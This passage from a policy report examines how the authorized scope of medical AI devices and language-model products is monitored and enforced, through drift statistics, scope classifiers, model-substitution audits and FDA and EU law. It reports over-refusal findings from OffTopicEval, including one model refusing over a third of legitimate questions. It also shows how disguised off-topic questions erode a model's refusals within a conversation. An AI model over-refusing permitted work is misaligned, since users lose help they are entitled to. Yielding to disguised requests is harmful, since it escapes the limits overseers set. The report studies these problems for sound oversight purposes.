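Stopping a system can harm patients too. At Mayo, technical failures sometimes left specialists without the output of an algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck. They took a median of 44 minutes to complete the work without it and 19 minutes with it. A failed license check would cause a similar delay. The authorization should therefore name a fallback, such as the previous approved version or manual work, and the hospital should keep enough trained staff to use it.

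These methods cannot restrain someone who has unencrypted weights, such as those of an openly published model, and a computer without the required controls, because a verifier has no key to withhold. License checks built into new chips would not affect the many chips already in use. A service such as a hospital's records system can still refuse to connect to an unattested copy, which protects that service but does not stop the copy from running elsewhere. A developer that wants to enforce limits through hardware must encrypt the weights before they leave its control.

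## Detecting use outside the authorized scope

A scope violation is any use or marketing of a system outside its authorized context. Technical controls prevent some violations, such as running an unapproved model, but they cannot establish whether a patient was eligible or what a doctor did with a result. Somebody has to look for those violations, some of which are much harder to find than others.

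### Who can see a violation

| Violation | Example | Evidence | Who is likely to see it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong equipment or software version | A clinic connects an unlisted retinal camera | Equipment logs and image headers | The hospital, or a maker that receives the images |
| Wrong patients or setting | A clinic screens someone who already has a diagnosis of retinopathy | Results linked to patient records | The hospital |
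| Wrong purpose or too much reliance | A pathologist opens the AI's mark before examining the slide | Observation, interviews, sometimes timestamps | Colleagues in the hospital |
| Conversation that drifts to another task | A patient asks an insulin app about antidepressants | The text of the conversation | The app's maker, or a model supplier that keeps the messages |

A company that runs its product in the cloud can check which cameras all its customers are using, if the camera names reach its server. But it usually cannot tell whether a patient had an earlier diagnosis, because that information is in the hospital's records. A model supplier may have the full text of a conversation without knowing which authorization applies. For example, a question about insulin doses is in scope for UpDoc but out of scope for an appointment-booking assistant built on the same model. The regulator normally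 sees none of this directly and relies on reports and inspections.

Timestamps sometimes reveal that a user relied on an AI system in a way its authorization doesn't allow. Paige Prostate's authorization requires the pathologist to examine the whole slide before viewing the software's result. If the log records the result being switched on two seconds after the slide was opened, the pathologist cannot have done this. A gap of three minutes would prove little, since the pathologist might have been doing something else.

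Mayo Clinic found one case of mistaken use by counting radiologists' recorded interactions with a body composition algorithm. Cook and colleagues describe a week in which the count rose far above its usual range. A new user who wanted kidney stone results from a different algorithm had also been clicking on the body composition results, and a click can allow a result into the patient's record. The team explained the error to the user and revised its training materials. The count would not have revealed a user who made the same mistake only once or twice.

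### Monitoring imaging AI

Equipment logs are the easiest place to start. Mayo's team uses data from previous years to set the normal range for each algorithm's weekly count, and the data used in development to set the ranges for image settings and patient demographics. If a detector developed on adults started receiving images of teenagers, such a check could raise an alert without anyone reviewing the results.

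Logs are a poor measure of actual use, however. An algorithm may run automatically on images whose results nobody needs, so counting runs overstates use. Counting clicks understates it, because a radiologist can read a result without clicking on it.

Input drift is a change in the images or patients a system receives. A hospital can detect it by comparing this month's images with a reference set. Suppose 30% of the reference images fall below a certain brightness, but 55% of this month's do. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of the tests Mayo uses, finds the largest such gap at any brightness level and assesses whether chance could explain it. A drift alarm doesn't establish that accuracy has changed, since the system may handle darker images just as well.

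The flag rate, the share of cases that the system flags, is closer to what matters. Suppose a detector normally flags 4% of patients, and a clinic wants to know if the rate has risen to 8%. The clinic accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.08 − 0.04)]² ≈ 190

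The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% test, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power. The clinic would investigate if the system flagged 13 or more of 190 patients. Because the threshold must be a whole number of patients, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time and detects the rise about 76% of the time, slightly below the 80% target.

A clinic with 20 patients a week would need almost ten weeks to collect 190 cases. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would take about 2,560 cases, or two and a half years. A large screening service could collect 190 cases in a day, but repeating the test every working day would produce about 11 false alarms a year. It should therefore use a stricter limit or wait for a second alarm before stopping the system. The UK study of Google's mammography system found changes large enough to detect.

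### When the flag rate stays the same

Accuracy can change while the flag rate stays the same, because changes in missed cases and false alarms can offset each other. In an invented example, 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have the disease, and the clinic replaces its camera.

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people flagged | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 22 of 980 | 30 of 980 |
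| Flag rate | 4% | 4% |
| Flags that are correct | 45% | 25% |

Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the flag rate is the same. The clinic is most likely to notice the change by tracking what specialists find in the flagged patients, because the share with disease has fallen by almost half. Checking the 960 patients who passed is less efficient. If experts reviewed 100 of them, they would find at least one missed case about 20% of the time with the old camera and 67% of the time with the new one.

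The flag rate can also change when accuracy has not. If the share of the clinic's patients with the disease rose to 40 in 1,000, the old camera's flag rate would rise to 5.8% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

This limits methods that correct drift automatically. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) matched a mammography model's scores on a new machine to its scores on an old one. For example, a score at the new machine's 90th percentile becomes the score at the old machine's 90th percentile. The method needs no diagnoses, and images from about 250 women were enough.

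On one unfamiliar machine, the correction raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others, it barely changed the index but restored the intended balance between missed cases and false alarms. But if scores rose because more patients had cancer, the same correction would lower them again and cause the system to miss some of the cancers. A hospital should therefore use it only after checking that the patients are similar. The authorization also has to permit the correction, because it changes which patients the system flags.

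Expert review can provide the missing diagnoses, but it is expensive. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual, reactive and dependent on such labels. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes warning doctors sooner by using a group of other models to assess confidence in each result from a brain hemorrhage detector. This would help with individual cases, but models with similar training may make the same mistake.

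Review matters most when no doctor reads the image. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses a proposal for the United Kingdom, suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI classified as normal. Without this check, a missed tumor might be discovered only when the patient became ill.

### Scope classifiers for language models

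A conversation with a language model product can move outside the product's authorized scope without any change in hardware or version. One way to detect this is with a scope classifier, a second program that labels each request as in or out of scope. The maker can use these labels to block requests or select them for review.

Suppose 0.5% of requests are out of scope, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 requests:

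| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 475 | 1,990 | 2,465 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 97,510 | 97,535 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 alarms (about 19%) are correct. If the product blocked every flagged request, it would block about four legitimate requests for each out-of-scope one. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of correct alarms to about 70%, while catching every out-of-scope request would barely change it.

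The share of flagged requests is also a misleading estimate of how often violations occur. Here it is 2.5%, five times the true rate. A maker that knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) / (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

With the numbers above, the estimate is (0.02465 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.5%. If the maker believed that the classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of in-scope requests, the estimate would drop to 0.18%. A regulator should therefore ask how the maker measured the wrong-flag rate, and on whose requests.

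### How well models keep to a task

Many products rely on the model itself to refuse requests outside its instructions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma et al., 2025) tested how well models do this by giving them written instructions for 21 narrow roles, such as a bank helper or a medical scheduler. It then asked them questions that belonged to the role, unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions disguised to look relevant. The table gives the results for the English-language tests.

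| Model | In-scope questions refused | Off-topic questions accepted | Disguised questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

A tester who counts only the off-topic questions a model accepts would rate GPT-4o mini as safe, even though it refused more than a third of legitimate questions. FDA's proposed scope-maintenance test would also count this over-refusal as a failure. Lei and colleagues combine refusals and acceptances into one score. GPT-5 scores 89%, but that average hides its weakness on disguised questions, so a drafter should set a separate limit for each kind of error.

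Once a model accepts one disguised question, it can become more likely to accept others. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3% after it had accepted one. The refusal rate of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model fell from 93% to 29%. A monitor that examines each message separately would miss this pattern. After one confirmed violation, the product could end the conversation or start a new one without the earlier text.

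Extra instructions help some models refuse out-of-scope questions but make others refuse legitimate ones. When a reminder to return to the original instructions followed each question, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current products would perform. The test is also easier than many real cases because an exam question is clearly unrelated to booking a medical appointment. When a patient with type 1 diabetes asks an app for type 2 diabetes about insulin, the question is much closer to the boundary of the app's authorized scope. A maker needs test questions that fall just outside its own product's scope.

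### Has the supplier changed the model?

A product can also leave its authorized configuration because the supplier changed the model behind the interface. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Of 24 endpoints (separate points of access to a model) at three such services, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. The test is probabilistic, so a failure is strong evidence of a different model but not proof. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

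In model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, an auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets. If replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources, the interface is probably not serving the same model as the trusted copy. The method needs many requests, so frequent checks are expensive.

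*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks each reply from the interface among replies that the auditor generates with a local copy of the model. If the same model produced them all, every rank should be equally likely. The auditor uses ordinary-looking prompts because a dishonest supplier could recognize test prompts and send them to the correct model.

A trusted copy is unnecessary if the aim is only to detect a change. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the words the model considered, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that these can reveal even a single step of further training. But many interfaces return only text.

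Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheap method that works with text alone:

1. The auditor sends many very short prompts, three times each, on the setting that should always select the most likely word.
2. The auditor keeps five prompts that produced more than one answer. For these, two words are almost tied, so a tiny change in the model can break the tie.
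3. The auditor records 50 answers to each prompt as a reference.
4. At each later check, the auditor sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with the reference.

If two words are exactly tied, three requests will all return the same word 25% of the time by chance. This will happen for all five prompts in only about 1 in 1,000 checks, so that result is good evidence of a change.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. For one of these, a supplier's public record confirmed that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a larger survey, the method could not find suitable prompts for about a fifth of the endpoints. It also does not identify what changed or whether the change matters. A device maker could run the method daily and repeat its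 acceptance tests after an alarm.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to identify a model by having it choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the choices form a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. In tests with 16 models, the method usually detected when one model had been completely replaced with another, but it sometimes also raised an alarm when only the system instructions or settings had changed. That is a false alarm for a customer checking whether a reseller is cheating, but it may be a correct one if the authorization fixes the instructions and settings.

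*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method for detecting suppliers that replace the claimed model in only some requests. The auditor uses a local copy of that model to calculate how surprising each reply is. An honest supplier's settings tend to make all the replies somewhat more or less surprising, so the method adjusts for that shift before counting the replies that remain extreme.

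With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, at the same size and from the developer's own platform. This is a serious gap for a device maker, because an older release is a plausible replacement. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

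Attestation would identify the model more directly, but only if the supplier's hardware measures the weights. Until suppliers routinely offer this, these statistical tests can help detect careless or undisclosed changes, though they are less effective against a supplier that tries to evade them.

### What public reports contain

Regulators learn of many device problems through adverse-event reports. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and for years the FDA published the reports in a database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 through 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

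Those two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. The database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate, and a careful company may report more. The categories can also mislead. In both reports classified as deaths, the reporters did not attribute the death to the device. One report classified as an injury concerned a missed heart problem that the company traced to an analyst's mistake.

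The information missing from these reports is especially important for detecting scope violations. Every report lacked the location of the event, which could help show that someone used a product in the wrong setting. The date was missing from 32% of reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

Some failures do not fit a system that relies on reports of individual malfunctions. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly wrong about the group, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, so no one would file a report. A gradual drop in accuracy after a clinic changes cameras could go unreported for the same reason.

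Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, combined adverse event reports from the FDA's MAUDE database with safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 826 of 903 AI devices. These 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that companies had recalled, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

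Use that differed from what the manufacturer expected was the most common type of problem reported among the recalled devices, affecting 12 of them. This category is the closest to a scope violation. Ren and colleagues conclude that such problems were the most common trigger for recalls, but their data show only that a device had both a usage problem and a recall, not that the problem caused the recall.

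The databases are also hard to search. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that device classifications have no codes specific to AI, so researchers had to screen records by hand. In March 2026, FDA announced that a combined system called AEMS would replace MAUDE that May. AEMS may make searching easier, but it cannot add details missing from the original reports.

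In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), FDA asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its six groups of questions covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources, triggers for closer investigation, users' behavior, and practical barriers, including privacy. FDA particularly wanted methods already used at large scale, and it said it was not proposing any policy. The questions about users are the most relevant to scope violations, but FDA did not ask directly how to detect use outside an authorization.

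Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit, is looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to agree on how to detect failures and to name the people authorized to switch a device off.

### Detection and privacy

The hardest violations to detect are often those that require the most private information. An equipment log can reveal an unlisted camera without identifying a patient, but checking for an earlier diagnosis requires medical records. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) advises hospitals to check that patients' consent forms cover the use of their data for monitoring. State laws and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, may also restrict what a hospital can share.

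Much of this checking can stay inside the hospital. Its own software could compare each result with the patient's record and send the maker only a monthly count, such as "14 of 600 patients had an earlier diagnosis." The maker would learn that the clinic has a problem without learning who the patients are. But neither the maker nor the regulator could verify the count without an audit.

Conversations are harder to protect because the evidence is the text itself. In the classifier example, a reviewer who read every alarm would read 1,990 legitimate requests, many of them about people's health, to find 475 violations. Finding the violations the classifier missed would be far more intrusive, because only 25 of the 97,535 unflagged requests were out of scope. A reviewer would have to read about 3,900 private requests for each violation found.

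That would be hard to justify for most products. The maker can measure missed violations with test conversations written by its staff or actors, as long as the conversations resemble what patients write. It can then limit human review to alarms, remove names first, and delete the text after a fixed period. If a product could cause a death, reading a small random sample of real conversations may still be worthwhile, because test conversations will not include everything patients do. The maker should tell patients about this before they start typing.

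## How limits on use are enforced

The response to a scope violation depends largely on who committed it. US device law gives the FDA considerable power over the company that sells a device but very little over the doctor who uses it.

### The maker and the clinic

A company that markets a cleared device for a new use, or changes it significantly without a new 510(k), can face charges of adulteration and misbranding. The device counts as "adulterated", even if it isn't contaminated, because the clearance doesn't cover it as sold. It therefore falls by default into the highest-risk class, and the company has no premarket approval for it. The device is "misbranded" if the company sold it without giving FDA the notice that the 510(k) rule requires, or without adequate directions for its actual purpose.

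Under section 1006 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA may not interfere when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition or disease. Use outside the labeling is called off-label use. An example is a clinic connecting LumineticsCore (the current name of IDx-DR) to a camera that the label doesn't list.

| What happens | Likely position under US device law |
|---|---|
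| The clinic connects the camera itself, and its doctors act on the results | Probably lawful off-label use |
| The maker notices the camera's name in its server logs and does nothing | No new intended use, because knowledge alone is not enough |
| The maker supplies an adapter or tells customers that the camera works | Marketing for a new use, which would probably need a new 510(k) |
| The clinic sells the combination to other clinics | The clinic may become a manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties |

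The second row follows from a 2021 amendment to 21 CFR 801.4, the rule on intended use. The amendment protects makers of authorized devices from liability for what doctors choose to do, but gives them little legal reason to act on what they find in their logs.

The off-label exemption doesn't fit an autonomous detector well, because it assumes that a doctor has weighed the risks for a particular patient. A primary care clinic might send every diabetic patient's photographs to LumineticsCore even if no one there can judge the images. Even if the exemption applied, the maker could treat the use of an unlisted camera as a breach of contract, and a patient whose disease the program missed could use the label as evidence in a malpractice suit.

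In 2020, FDA banned electric shock devices for treating self-injury and aggression but not for other purposes. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021, ruling that it interfered with the practice of medicine. Congress responded in December 2022 by allowing FDA to ban a device for particular uses. FDA must still find substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, so the power is of little help when a clinic uses an AI system with a camera outside its authorization.

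### Three warning letters

FDA usually begins formal action against a company with a published warning letter. The company has 15 business days to reply, and FDA threatens seizure, an injunction or civil penalties if the company does not correct the violations. The letter doesn't stop sales. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that companies cannot challenge warning letters in court because the letters are not final decisions.

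| | iRhythm, 2023 | Exer Labs, 2025 | WHOOP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Zio AT heart monitor | Exer Scan movement analysis | Blood pressure estimates from a wristband |
| Authorized scope | Long-term monitoring of adults not in critical care | Exercise measurement, under an exemption from 510(k) review | None for blood pressure |
| Alleged breach | Marketing for high-risk patients, and uncleared design changes | Marketing AI to screen for, diagnose and treat disorders | Selling a medical device as a wellness feature |
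| What FDA demanded | Corrections and a new 510(k) | An end to distribution for those uses, and quality-system corrections | Corrections, including authorization |
| Outcome | Sales continued, and FDA later cleared the changes | Still listed as exempt after the letter | Sales continued, and FDA closed the case in June 2026 |

FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023) concerns a patch that records the heartbeat and sends irregular rhythms to a monitoring center. FDA had cleared the patch for patients who do not need urgent warnings, but iRhythm offered it for "near real-time monitoring" of "high-risk patients." The company proposed deleting "high-risk" and describing the service as "near real time cardiac event monitoring." FDA rejected this wording because it still implied that doctors would receive timely warnings of life-threatening rhythms.

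The difference in scope mattered because the device stopped transmitting after 100 patient-reported events or 500 automatically detected ones. A final report might be soon enough for a low-risk patient, but a high-risk patient could have a dangerous rhythm without the doctor hearing about it until monitoring ended. The complaints FDA reviewed about this limit included two deaths, although FDA did not establish in the letter that the limit had caused them.

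iRhythm had also adjusted an algorithm in September 2019 and concluded that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. FDA disagreed almost four years later, holding that the change needed clinical data and a new 510(k). A maker that decides for itself that a change is minor therefore remains exposed long afterward.

According to Bloomberg Law's *IRhythm Receives FDA Warning Letter After Inspection* (2023), FDA's warning letter to iRhythm did not directly restrict production or shipment, or require the company to withdraw any product. In October 2024, FDA cleared design changes that iRhythm had made without submitting an application.

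In the second case, FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), a regulation rather than a product review set the scope of permitted use. Equipment that measures exercise during rehabilitation is exempt from 510(k) review, and Exer Labs had listed its AI tool in that category. But its website advertised the tool for diagnosing and treating muscle and joint disorders and for screening people with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. FDA considered diagnosis a different intended use, which put the product outside the exemption.

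Inspectors also found that Exer Labs had no procedures for design control or complaints. The exemption does not excuse a company from these requirements, and without complaint procedures the company would have had trouble learning of any misdiagnoses by its tool. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, noted after the letter that the product was still listed as exempt. Companies enter these listings in the database themselves, so a listing does not assure a buyer that FDA agrees with the exemption.

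FDA made a similar allegation that August in *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025). Covington (2025) reports that, under the same exemption, the company marketed an app to "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's disease.

### WHOOP and the limits of a warning

WHOOP's wristband estimates blood pressure each morning with a model the company trained on more than 32,000 sleep sessions, according to SGB Online. WHOOP called this a wellness feature, which would place it outside device law. FDA explained why it disagreed in *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). Under 21 CFR 801.4, the agency can infer intended use from a company's statements, the product's design, and the circumstances of its distribution.

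FDA decided that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh the design of its blood pressure feature, which showed users an estimate on a color-coded gauge with a target range. FDA considers blood pressure inherently linked to diagnosing hypertension, and it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. By the same reasoning, one sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to keep an AI product out of a regulated use.

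WHOOP had told FDA before the letter that it would continue selling the feature, and Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the company refused again in August to withdraw it. FDA revised its wellness guidance in January 2026. It closed the case on June 17 in *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), stating that it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified."

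Both the product and the policy had changed by then, so the outcome does not show which change was decisive. WHOOP had kept the feature running for the 11 months between the two letters. The close-out does not cover WHOOP's other features or later changes to this one, and it is a decision not to enforce the rules rather than an authorization.

### FDA's pilot for unauthorized devices

FDA is using the same kind of promise more deliberately in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). Selected companies may offer digital devices to some Medicare patients before FDA authorizes them for that use. FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) gives the main terms:

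- The device must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, for a listed condition such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain or depression.
- It must not present a potential for serious risk to patients.
- The company must collect data on real use, share them with FDA, and use them in a later application for authorization.
- FDA expects to choose up to about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

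In return, a company can ask FDA not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorization. It can also request relief from the rules on experimental devices, informed consent and ethics review, and FDA decides case by case. Relief from those rules deserves scrutiny because the patients are helping to produce the evidence on whether the device works.

The promise applies only in connection with ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays organizations for measurable improvements in patients' health. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* confirms that offering the device elsewhere would fall outside the pilot. Using a payment program as the context is an unusual form of context binding. Billing records should make compliance fairly easy to check, but a patient's type of insurance has little to do with how well an AI system performs.

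FDA had chosen four companies by September 2026. The table combines descriptions from FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), MedTech Dive, Giese, and MedTech Dive's report on Cadence.

| Company | Use in the pilot | People or conditions excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose monitoring with AI insights, and help in screening for diabetes | None listed |
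| Cadence | Adjusting blood pressure medicine within preset limits | Heart failure, pregnancy, active cancer, dialysis for kidney failure |
| Limbic | Therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent | Suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia, eating disorders, frail people over 80 |
| SonderMind | An app used alongside therapy or medication | Suicidality, mania, psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder |

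Limbic's product, Unpacked, gives the language model the most to do. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the agent conducts 20-minute cognitive behavioral therapy sessions. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over.

Some of the exclusions are hard to enforce because a patient can become suicidal after enrolling. Limbic uses a classifier to detect messages that suggest a risk of suicide or of abuse to others. Giese reports that it had an F1 score of 0.69 in a published study. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 31% of risky messages, and about 31% of its alarms would be false. The actual miss rate could be higher or lower, and the version now in use may be better. A company that relies on such an exclusion should report the share of missed cases separately from the F1 score.

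FDA asks for evidence of adequate safety and a "reasonable expectation" of benefit, and it has not evaluated whether the participating devices are effective for these uses. Giese goes further and interprets Limbic's selection as FDA's agreement that there is enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market.

It is also unclear how the pilot would end for a device with disappointing data. FDA set no penalty or fixed deadline in its notice, although it will discuss a timetable with each company. Medicare can expel organizations that miss its quality or safety standards. An expelled organization would lose both the payment and the setting that FDA's promise covers. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* questions whether FDA has the legal authority to exempt chosen companies while requiring authorization from makers of similar devices.

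### When the user has to follow the instructions

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer, meaning an organization that uses an AI system in its work, must take technical and organizational measures to follow the provider's instructions for use if the system is high-risk. It must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

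A hospital that connected an unlisted camera to a high-risk detector could therefore be breaking the law itself. However, the limit would have to be in the instructions. If the provider named the camera only in a technical file, the hospital's duty would not cover it.

| Breach | Maximum fine | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Use or sale of a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
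| Provider's duties for a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% | Yes |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | €15 million or 3% | Yes |
| Deployer's duty to follow instructions | €15 million or 3% | No |

For large companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A private hospital group with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is €6 million. For small companies, the lower figure applies. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital could have the same duty without facing the same penalty.

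For medical devices, the duty takes effect in August 2028, along with the other postponed high-risk rules. Until then, national law may impose some limits on use. Germany's ordinance on operating medical devices, for example, already allows users to operate a device only for its intended purpose.

### Tesla's written limit

Tesla's Autopilot illustrates the difference between instructions and technical controls. The owner's manual limited Autosteer, the feature that keeps the car in its lane, to highways with ramps and no cross traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In 2017, after investigating a fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and other carmakers use technical safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board cannot compel companies to follow its recommendations.

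The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation in August 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and extra checks when drivers used Autosteer off the highway, but did not block it there altogether. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access.

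NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and it criticized the system for checking drivers' attention too weakly given how much it let them do. It immediately began examining whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse.

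By early 2026, NHTSA had not published a conclusion on the remedy. In January, Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States. In February, California's motor vehicle department dropped a threat to suspend Tesla's sales license after the company stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there. These changes did little to enforce the old highway limit, because cars already on the road kept the feature and Tesla promoted its Full Self-Driving system, which drivers can also use on city streets while supervising it.

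General Motors was stricter with Super Cruise, which works only on roads the company has mapped. A similar location check would probably have prevented much of the off-highway use of Autosteer, although it would not have made drivers on highways pay attention. Such a check is a good model for enforcing other clear limits, such as a requirement for a named camera or software version.

### Contracts for general-purpose models

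For a general-purpose model, the supplier is often the only party that can enforce limits on use quickly. Its usage policy is part of the contract with the customer. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for instance, prohibits tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A supplier that finds a violation can block a response, warn the customer, suspend the account, or end access without first getting a court's permission.

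Suspending a customer quickly can also cause harm. If a supplier suspends a company whose product summarizes hospital notes, every hospital that uses it may lose the service, including those that followed the rules. A contract for an important service should therefore provide for notice and a fallback, with an exception for immediate danger. Suspension is also less effective against a determined violator, who may open another account or buy access through an undocumented reseller.

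Contractual limits also depend on the supplier wanting to enforce them and the customer continuing to accept them. In a 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, stopped accepting the company's limits. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025.

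Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the history from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." The dispute then moved quickly:

- **January 2026:** Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
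- **February 24:** Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days.
- **February 26:** Anthropic refused.
- **March 3:** Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk.
- **March 6:** The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk that the law covered. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.

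The department and Anthropic fundamentally disagree about who should set the limit. The department's position has some force, because a military that needs a supplier's permission for lawful operations may not have it at a critical moment. Anthropic's position also has a basis in ordinary commerce, where a company can usually decide which services to sell. The September ruling allows the department to exclude Claude but does not require Anthropic to change its terms.

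The exclusion also covers contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department, so it affects companies that were not part of the negotiation. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

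A government has more bargaining power over a usage policy than a small customer does. A small customer that rejects the policy loses access, while a government can move to a supplier with fewer restrictions and penalize the one that refused. Anthropic's terms still limited the use of Claude, but they could not prevent the department from doing the same things with another model. A limit that has to hold for every supplier and every customer therefore needs to be in law.

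### Speed, reach and deterrence

| Remedy | Speed | Who is within reach | Main deterrent |
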